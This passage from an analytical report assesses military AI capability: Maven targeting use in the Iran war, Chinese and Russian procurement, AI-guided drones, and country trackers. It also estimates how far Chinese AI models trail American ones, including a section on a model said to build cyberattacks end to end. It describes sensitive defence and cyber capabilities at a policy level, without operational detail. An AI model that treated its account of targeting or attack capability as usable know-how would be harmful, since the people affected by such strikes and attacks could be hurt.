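| Drone swarm | China | More than 200 drones in one test, January 2026 | Demonstrated |
| Cheap attack drones | Iran | 4,400 launched in 39 days, 2026 | Used in combat; AI content not shown |
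| AI in military information systems | France | €50 million contract, December 2025 | Bought |

### Targeting and command software

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. It now puts information from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted communications on one map, and Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a box around a possible target. An operator selects the target and compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or other weapon that could reach it. The operator then orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

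All US combatant commands now use Maven, some of them for logistics, readiness and budgeting as well, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September 2026, though these figures don't measure how competently people use it. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that fewer than half of Pentagon employees use AI at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions whether the US military can transform itself with AI soon, especially where AI has to be built into physical equipment.

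In Iran, American forces struck about 340 targets a day for 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's breakdown, which includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Estimates of how much AI contributed differ widely. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo that day was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison isolates AI's effect, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and munitions are within range.

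It is also unclear what the language models in Maven did. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that it was used mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people still directed the targeting. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war.

No public evidence shows how accurate the system was. On the first day of the war, a US strike on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 156 people, or more than 170 by other counts. Officials blamed maps that still showed the school as part of a military base, and Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a role. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's early use in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found no evidence that the system reduced harm. More targeting capacity also becomes less useful once a force runs out of targets. According to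 O'Connor, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington by July that his target list was mostly exhausted.

Israel used AI targeting in Gaza before the United States used it on this scale in Iran. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israeli forces said one system could generate 100 targets a day. His statement is good evidence that the system existed and worked quickly, but poor evidence of how many of those targets were valid or how many Israel struck.

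China is much harder to assess. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The number of awards between May and December rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, but companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of those groups.

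The Chinese total of $535.5 million leaves out classified purchases and covers everything from language models to virtual-reality equipment. Comparing it with the $2.3 billion that the Pentagon wants for two programmes in a single year therefore doesn't show whether China is far behind. The 9,000 tenders and 2,857 awards can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the award data have a gap in early 2023 and nobody has matched each award to a tender.

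The procurement records are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has fielded. In many tenders, the PLA seeks help with finding American ships and submarines or countering satellites. In others, it seeks software to help commanders make decisions, a demand that Probasco and colleagues link to its low opinion of its own officers' judgement. Small budgets and deadlines of three to six months suggest that most of these purchases are experiments. China has therefore tried to develop many pieces of targeting and command software, but outsiders do not know which of them soldiers use.

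Russia instead uses separate tools for separate jobs. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student paper written for a United Nations research institute, describes a program called Glaz that extracts coordinates from drone video. Another, Groza, calculates firing data, and ZOV Maps shows units their position. Such tools can speed up artillery without advanced AI, and a ballistic calculator may contain no AI at all.

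### Long-range targeting networks

A missile with a range of thousands of kilometres is of little use against a moving ship unless someone keeps updating the ship's position. China is trying to do this with a network of satellites, aircraft, drones and launchers, which American officials call a "kill web". In such a network, AI is meant to sort the incoming data, identify targets and suggest which weapon to use.

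Some of the parts are visible. Morris and colleagues report that the H-6J bomber has appeared for the first time with reconnaissance pods, which let it find targets for other weapons. They also expect the WZ-8, a rocket-powered drone that flies at twice the speed of sound, to locate the target one last time before an anti-ship missile arrives. Satellite images from January 2024 show a full-size mock-up of an American aircraft carrier on a range in the Taklamakan Desert.

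There is much less evidence that these parts work together. In December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, said that China had built its own version of the Joint Fires Network and had added AI to it over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds may have seen classified intelligence, but he gave no quantities and was speaking at a defence policy conference, where warnings about China support calls for spending. The inventory should therefore list the network as a claim.

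The American equivalent isn't finished either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its plan to connect all its sensors and weapons, and was not tracking progress towards specific goals. Maven is one part of that plan.

### Machine vision in drones

Ukraine and Russia provide the best combat evidence for AI in weapons. Ukraine makes drones that can finish an attack under jamming, and others that fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. The Bumblebee drone, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 and has flown thousands more since.

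Some Russian Lancets carry smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers that let a drone recognise targets on board. The newer Z-16E reconnaissance drone can detect and track targets automatically and pass them to a Lancet. The count of 2,800 Lancet strikes does not separate those in which software chose or tracked the target from those in which a pilot did, so it is only an upper limit on AI-guided strikes in that period.

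Drone totals reveal even less about AI. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, and most drones in use today are remotely piloted or follow simple instructions such as flying to a set point. Even 10,000 Bumblebee flights would equal only 0.25% of a year's production. Other Ukrainian models also have machine vision, so the true share of drones with it is higher, but no public count exists. Britain's deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 drones in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, but these totals don't show how many could guide themselves.

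### What country trackers count

Several websites and research groups rate countries by their military AI activity. The *Global Military AI Tracker*, last updated in June 2026, covers 73 countries and leaves out the United States and China. It lists documented military AI activity in all 73, so its headline measure can't distinguish France from the least active country on the list.

The result follows from the tracker's definitions. The tracker counts a partnership if a developer's models are "credibly positioned for use" by a country's armed forces, intelligence services or defence contractors, even if nobody uses them yet. It also counts a national AI strategy with security implications as a military AI policy. It finds such a strategy or policy in 54 countries. Another 19 have some activity but no such strategy or policy.

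France is an example of a well-documented entry. It set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and awarded Airbus a €50 million contract in December 2025 to put AI into its forces' information systems. In January 2026, Reuters reported that France had also signed a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral. The country plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. All of this is evidence of funding and intent. It will become capability only if the suppliers deliver, the forces connect the software to their own data and train people to use it, and the resulting systems withstand enemy interference.

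Turkey, India and South Korea spend enough on their militaries to meet the tracker's criteria, so they too count as having "activity", but that is no basis for estimating what their forces have in service. Investment totals have the same weakness. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* reports that private investment in defence exceeded $48 billion in 2025 and that South Korea, Israel, Britain, Ukraine and the European Union have growing industries for AI with both civilian and military uses. The paper expressly does not assess how useful that AI is on the battlefield. Trackers and investment figures help an analyst decide where to look for evidence of fielded systems.

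### Do drones and AI level the field?

Scharre argues that the United States is losing the technological advantage it has relied on since the Cold War. Cheap drones need no special technology, so the United States can't stop rivals from building them. Distillation keeps Chinese AI models only a few months behind American ones. Scharre writes that within months every military and armed group will have access to AI tools like those the United States used in Iran. The advantage will then depend on who uses them best, and he thinks American forces are slow to change.

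The Iran war is his main example. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. A Shahed drone costs about $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million. At those prices, the 4,400 drones cost about as much as 38 Patriots. The United States used roughly half its Patriots in the war, and replacing the interceptors it fired will take years.

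This is strong evidence that a weaker state can make a war expensive, but weaker evidence about AI. Missiles, not drones, hit the early-warning aircraft and the five refuelling planes that Scharre lists among the American losses, and he does not claim that AI guided the missiles. Iran gained the power to hurt its opponent, but it had nothing comparable to the American ability to strike hundreds of targets a day across a whole country.

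Conditions in Ukraine also favour cheap drones. Justin Bronk notes in Foreign Affairs that neither side controls the air or has managed large armoured offensives since mid-2023. Small infantry groups attack fixed lines through minefields, and short-range drones are very effective against these groups. A military that controlled the air might need such drones less and could attack the people who launch them.

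Scharre writes that the United States has no discernible advantage in emerging technologies, but also that total compute will determine a country's AI power and that Washington should use export controls to hold China back. If compute matters that much, the large American lead in it is an advantage. His claim that the United States has no advantage is more convincing if it covers only drones and models, where access is spreading, and not the capacity to run AI on a large scale.

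The Chinese academic writing described in Defense News concedes an overall gap with the United States, which is further evidence against parity. Academics who want more money for modernisation have a reason to stress weakness, just as American officials have a reason to stress Chinese strength. But the PLA's tenders support the academics, because they show it spending money to fix the same weaknesses. The tenders date from 2023 and 2024, and China may have partly closed the gap since then. The evidence fits an American lead in large-scale targeting, a possible Chinese lead in swarms and rough equality in access to basic tools.

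### Is concentration growing?

The answer differs by layer, and for one of the most important layers the data do not exist.

| Layer | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Probably concentrating in the United States | Moderate |
| Best AI models | A few American and Chinese companies make them; others gain similar abilities later | Moderate |
| Large targeting networks | American use is growing fast; Chinese use is unknown | Low |
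| Open-weight models | Spreading | High |
| Cheap drones | Use is spreading; production and parts are much less evenly spread | High for use, moderate for production |

Targeting networks are the hardest capability to count. Suppose an analyst measures them by number of users and compares only the United States and China. The concentration index would be 1 if the United States had 100,000 users and China had none, and 0.5, the lowest possible value for two states, if each had 100,000. Public evidence can't rule out either case, so the index could be anywhere in that range. Maven's growth shows that American capacity is rising, but not whether the American share is rising too.

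More states are also gaining access to targeting networks without building them. NATO allies use Maven, which runs on one American company's software. Counting every state that has a targeting network therefore shows the capability spreading, but counting only those that control one may not.

Cheap drones have a similar split between users and suppliers. Iran supplied thousands to Russia, which then built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs, and armed groups can buy or assemble their own. Production is far less evenly spread than use. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, 80 times the number the US Army is acquiring. Small military drones grew out of a hobby market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, and American-made models often still contain Chinese parts. China could therefore gain power over supply while drones spread to more users.

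Open-weight models spread the most easily. The PLA has asked in tenders for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its weights, and a much poorer military could use the same files. Running them for thousands of users takes secure computing power, which even the Pentagon is short of. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called compute one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges because it can't use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. Mazol was asking Congress to fund government-owned data centres, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but the security rule he described is a real constraint.

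Compute is probably becoming more concentrated, while simple drones and good open models are reaching more states and armed groups. The evidence doesn't show that military AI as a whole is becoming either more or less concentrated. Which trend matters more depends on the war. A force defending a trench line can do a great deal with cheap drones and downloaded software, but finding and striking hundreds of targets a day across a country the size of Iran still takes satellites, aircraft, secure data centres and thousands of trained staff.

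### Data that would settle the question

Scharre proposes that the Pentagon track how much computing power its classified and unclassified networks have, how much of it is in use, how many people use AI each month and how many tokens they consume. He also wants the Pentagon to test whether AI makes work faster and more accurate. These figures would improve the American half of the inventory, but judging whether capability is becoming more concentrated would also require the same figures for China at two or more dates, which Beijing is unlikely to publish.

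Some substitute measures are feasible. For drones, the most useful would be the share of strikes in which machine vision guided the final approach, along with hit rates for machine-guided and piloted drones under similar jamming. Investigators could estimate part of this by examining wreckage for onboard processors. For swarms, repeated use by ordinary units would be better evidence than a televised display of a larger swarm. Morris and colleagues report that the PLA has already made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements, so later exercises may show whether it adds AI-controlled swarms.

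The command software experiments that the PLA ordered in 2023 and 2024 had short deadlines, so most should have ended by now. If the PLA adopted the software that succeeded, procurement records for 2025 and 2026 should contain larger repeat orders and contracts for maintenance and training. If the records contain only more small experiments, either adoption is slow or the PLA has moved its serious purchases out of public view.

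## Measuring a lead in AI models in months

Outsiders can measure a lead in AI models more easily than a lead in fielded systems, because companies offer most of their models to the public. Anyone can test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers. Even so, 2026 estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about six weeks to eight months. Most of that spread comes from differences in what analysts compare and how they convert scores into time.

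### Putting models on one scale

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models eventually score near its maximum. The American model GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from April 2026, scored 100% and 97% on one set of competition maths problems, so the set can show almost no difference between them. SemiAnalysis therefore scores models against the best result of their era. This allows comparison within an era, but a model that scored 90 in 2023 is very different from one that scored 90 in 2026.

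The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models from different years on one scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam marking that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst's essay, explains how it works. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

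score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50% on it. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided other models link them through shared tests.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models began working through problems step by step before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

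The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version in which every task has the same slope. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

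### From points to months

Analysts can convert a gap in points into time in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current score. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current score, so it requires a forecast. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

Dividing the gap by the leader's rate of progress gives a quick estimate of the lag. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of just under seven months. But when Epoch AI matched models by date over the same period, it found a lag of four months.

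Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats ties. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch refits the whole scale on many resampled versions of the data. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these refits. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher lengthens the lag to six months, which accounts for two of the three months' difference. The remaining month comes from comparing real releases, which arrive in jumps, with a smooth trend line.

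Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows both effects. Epoch's May data gave it 151.6 points. The best American model then had 157.7, a gap of 6.1 points, or a little over five months at the trend rate. Matching by date gives nearly the same lag, because the American frontier was last below 151.6 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. If Kimi K2.6 is instead treated under the tie rule as matching every American model up to 154.2 points, the matching date moves to 4 February 2026 and the lag falls to two and a half months.

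Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 points. The gap jumped to 7.8 points, while the backward-looking lag grew by only three days. The gap in points changes as soon as the leader releases a higher-scoring model, but the backward-looking lag shrinks only when the follower releases something.

| Method, applied to January–May 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|
| 8 points at 14 points a year | 6.9 months |
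| The same, using Epoch's 90% range of 7 to 11 points | 6.0 to 9.4 months |
| Matching dates, central estimate must be higher | 6 months |
| Matching dates, statistical ties count | 4 months |

The gap in early 2026 was therefore probably four to nine months, most likely six or seven. A figure of "four months" quoted without the tie rule is the low end of that range. Estimates for individual models are even less certain. The 90% range for Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a spread equal to more than four months of progress.

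### The competing estimates

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. It found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The 14-month gap in 2023–24, before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, raises the average.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so analysts often use the open-weight lag to estimate the Chinese lag. The two differed in earlier years, partly because some of the best open models were American. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the open-weight lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, less than half the Chinese average over almost the same period. By December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Chinese.

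CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was eight months behind the American frontier, and that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly the same amount. Epoch's figure from the same spring is four months, but the two organisations agree about DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and Epoch gives it 149.2 points against GPT-5's 150. Epoch's lag is shorter because it follows the best open model on each day, which was usually not DeepSeek V4 Pro, and because it counts a tie as catching up.

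The gap that looks smallest comes from Stanford's *AI Index*, which, according to Elbaum, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in early 2026, down from 17% in 2023. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Arena ratings work like chess ratings. If the leader is rated about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is roughly 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answers about 56% of the time. The percentage doesn't measure time, and it depends on where the rating scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6%, even though the models were the same.

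*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so an average over many days is longer than a lag measured on release day.

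The choice of index affects the measured lead as much as the method does. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's main index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short coding tasks, and about five months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

Another measure is the length of task a model can complete in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models do. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, and a factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so open models lag by 4.4 months.

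| Lag | Date | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months on average (4 to 14) | 2023–25 | Best Chinese and American models, ECI | Epoch AI |
| 2.7%, with no time given | March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, votes on answers | Stanford, cited by Elbaum |
| 8 months | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, tests in five fields | CAISI |
| 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) | January–May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | Epoch AI |
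| About 1.5 or 5 months | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier, two indexes | scaling01 |
| 4.4 months | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, task length | Mozilla |
| 3 months | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, Artificial Analysis | Raschka |

Each row of the table measures the gap differently, so the drop from seven months in the top row to three in the bottom row does not show that the gap shrank. Epoch's two open-weight estimates are the most comparable, and they rose slightly, from three months to four. The gap in ECI points then fell from an average of 8 in the spring to about 5 on 1 September. Mozilla's comment that the gap "resets every release cycle" fits this record better than a steady trend in either direction does.

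Forecasts that extended a trend have predicted catch-up both too early and too late. Dborin, in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag and concluded that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that day. scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it in April. But by 4 November, seven months after the announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro had outscored Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about level with Mythos Preview. That comparison used an Artificial Analysis index rather than the ECI.

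### What the scores miss

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes it look better than it is. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included two that the developer could not have trained on. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, a wider comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. An analyst who has only public scores should probably add a few months to the lag they show.

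Unreleased American models make the lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and the public could not use a model of the same class until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Measuring from internal use instead of public release would add 105 days to the lead, about as much as Raschka's whole lag. The right date depends on who has access, because a model that only a company's researchers can use is of no use to the armed forces.

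Chinese companies also keep some models private. Alibaba has sold access to models in its Max series without releasing the weights. In May 2026, its Qwen3.7-Max scored 2.5 ECI points above the best open-weight model, so using open models to represent China would have overstated its lag by about two months. Models that Chinese companies or the Chinese military keep entirely to themselves would shorten the true lag further, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

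Averages also hide differences in the skills that matter to armed forces. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in spatial reasoning, compared with four months overall. Epoch tested spatial reasoning with photographs of half-built furniture. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on science questions, scoring 90% against 96%, but far behind on difficult cybersecurity problems, scoring 32% against 71%. None of CAISI's five fields covers finding vehicles in radar images or planning an air campaign, so a general lag is only a rough guide to those skills.

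### Cyber capability as a test case

Among military uses of AI, cyber operations have the best public testing. A clear lead in this area began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks end to end without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) judged it about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

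| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff have Mythos Preview | −42 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces it | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| 16 June | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 163 |
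| 4 November | Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

The lead over other American companies lasted weeks at most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and they came out 16 days apart.

Open-weight models took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 matched American models from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. That put it four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured in 2025. GLM-5.2 had not matched Mythos Preview. These findings do not support Uren's (2026) argument, made a month earlier in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already closed the gap.

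GLM-5.3 came much closer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared its ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview and wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived". If they are right, the lead lasted at most 163 days, or 5.4 months, because CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 by 17 September. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, which has no such commercial interest, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cyber.

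Epoch AI's figures allow for a slightly longer lead. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that gap is counted back from the article's publication in mid-October, it leads to mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. If it is counted back from mid-September, it leads to a date before the announcement, and GLM-5.3 would have been slightly weaker than Mythos Preview.

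Kimi K3.1 Pro is indirect evidence that the lead did not last much beyond seven months. It already scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index when its weights came out on 4 November, 211 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. But the index measures general capability, and a model can match another overall while remaining weaker in cyber.

The best estimate is that Anthropic's lead over open-weight models lasted five to seven months from the announcement, or six to eight from the first internal use. Its lead over the best private Chinese model may have been shorter. While the lead over open-weight models lasted, defenders with access to Anthropic's model could repair flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool. American companies had released stronger models by the end of that lead, so the United States was still ahead in cyber after others reached this level of ability.

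A follower can also make up for weaker models by running them more often. AISI spent about $85 to run one long simulated attack with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

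### How a lead erodes

Followers learn from publications what methods exist and which ones work. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. DeepSeek matched the early version with its R1 model on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, and then published both the method and the weights. Secrecy about this major advance therefore gave OpenAI a lead of about four months. DeepSeek may have needed little more than the knowledge that the approach worked.

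Open weights limit how far behind any state has to be. A government with no AI industry could download Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and have a model 64 days behind the public frontier, if it had the chips to run it. For most countries, this route to a capable model matters far more than any other. By releasing open weights, China also gives away much of its own lead over smaller powers.

The effect of distillation is much harder to measure. Elbaum calls distillation a major reason for the narrowing gap and cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers taught a small model to follow instructions for about $600. They started with a model that Meta had already trained, and Elbaum puts the cost of that training at $82,000. The experiment shows that copying behaviour is cheap once a capable base model exists, but it doesn't show that distillation can replace the original training.

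Anthropic says it has traced large distillation campaigns to Chinese companies. scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about autumn 2025. Heavy distillation could explain this, but so could tuning to popular tests or the advantage of following a path that others have found. Distillation contributes something, but no public evidence shows how much.

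Baptista reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems with American models, which is a direct use of distillation. Researchers who do this can benefit from an American model soon after its release, without waiting for a Chinese company to match it. Papers and patents are evidence of research, but the systems they describe may never have reached a military unit.

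Theft of a model's weights could eliminate the lag for that model. A spy who copied Mythos Preview on the first day of internal use would have had it 205 days before CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3. Theft is therefore the most damaging route in a single case, but its overall effect is unknown because a successful thief has good reason to conceal it. The thief also needs enough chips to run the stolen model, which becomes outdated as quickly as any other.

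Researchers who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Public data don't show how many months this is worth, but the American industry offers a rough check. Meta and xAI can hire from the leading American laboratories without crossing a border, yet in August 2026 their newest models had about 155 and 156 ECI points, slightly below Kimi K3's 157, though the error bars overlap. Easy access to experienced staff therefore does not guarantee a place at the frontier.

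### What preserves a lead

A company that withholds its best model stops outsiders from using or distilling it. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to put liaison staff inside AI companies and to arrange a period of exclusive access before each important public release. Mythos Preview had its limited release 63 days before the public release of Fable 5, so a similar arrangement might give the armed forces about two months. They would benefit only if they could put a model to use that quickly. Companies would also have to delay income from their best products while competitors released theirs.

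Security can prevent theft from shortening the lag, but it doesn't stop rivals from learning from a model's public outputs or developing the same ability themselves.

More compute seems to lengthen a lead at the frontier surprisingly little. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, a gap that export controls help maintain, yet its models are only months ahead. The compute advantage matters more once both sides have similar models, because compute determines how many copies a state can run and how fast they work. Other things being equal, a state with seven times the compute could run seven times as many copies of the same model. scaling01 therefore argues that China's lag in scores understates the American lead in a war.

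Closed companies may also gain from having more users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training continuously on users' feedback could become the first technical area where closed companies clearly dominate. Developers of open-weight models see little of how people use downloaded copies, so they have less feedback to learn from. A leader could also gain if its models speed up its own research. Neither effect has yet produced a steadily widening gap in the scores.

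## Turning a lead in models into a military lead

The best American models are months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but armed forces may need years to put a model to use. Three numbers determine which side has a military capability first:

military lead = model lag + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Suppose the leader's forces get a model in month 0 and need 24 months to use it effectively in operations. The follower gets an equivalent model in month 7 but needs only 12 months. The leader fields the capability in month 24 and the follower in month 19, so the leader's military lead is 7 + 12 − 24 = −5 months, which means the follower is five months ahead.

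### Which number matters most

| Case (all figures in months) | Model lag | Leader's adoption time | Follower's adoption time | Military lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 | 24 | 12 | −5 |
| Model lag halves | 3.5 | 24 | 12 | −8.5 |
| Model lag rises to a year | 12 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Leader adopts twice as fast | 7 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Follower takes twice as long | 7 | 24 | 24 | 7 |
| Both take three years | 7 | 36 | 36 | 7 |
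| Leader adopts in one month | 7 | 1 | 12 | 18 |

A month of model lag affects the military lead as much as a month of adoption time, so the one that varies more matters more. Estimates of China's model lag in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, while adoption times range from days to more than a decade. In the starting case, even a 12-month model lag, the low end of what Anthropic hopes to lock in, produces only a tie. Halving the leader's adoption time gives it a seven-month military lead.

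A lead in models survives slow adoption if both sides are equally slow. If both take three years to adopt a capability, the side whose models are seven months ahead still fields it seven months earlier. The Cipher Brief calls the gap in models "effectively meaningless" for military purposes because armed forces take years to absorb AI, but long adoption times matter because they make small percentage differences in those times important. If the follower needs 36 months and the leader takes 20% longer, the leader loses 7.2 months, which is enough to cancel its lead.

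The equation holds only if both adoption times refer to the same use and the same standard of effectiveness. The relevant lag may be shorter than the gap between the two countries' best models. Chinese military researchers work with some American models, and for that work the lag is close to zero. A follower can also watch the leader's wars and skip the experiments that failed, so its adoption time partly depends on what the leader has done.

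### Two theories of adoption time

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. In his later article on AI, he writes that the financial burden depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational burden is heavy if the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots.

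On this theory, a language model that summarises intelligence reports should spread quickly, because it is cheap and leaves most people's jobs in place. The military lead would then last about as long as the lead in models. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects first-mover advantages to be limited in most uses because AI is a general-purpose technology.

Replacing crewed aircraft with drones is much harder for an organisation, and hardest for the force with the best aircraft. Leading militaries struggle to make the case for disruptive change while they believe they are ahead, so a follower could adopt first. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives an example from 2016, when the general who ran the US Army's aviation centre argued against buying more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

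Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it. Ding and Dafoe use the electrification of factories to explain why spreading it takes so long. Factories gained little by replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their power systems so that each machine had its own motor, which required better machine tools and electrical storage. A headquarters that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures is at the same stage as a factory that has only replaced its steam engine.

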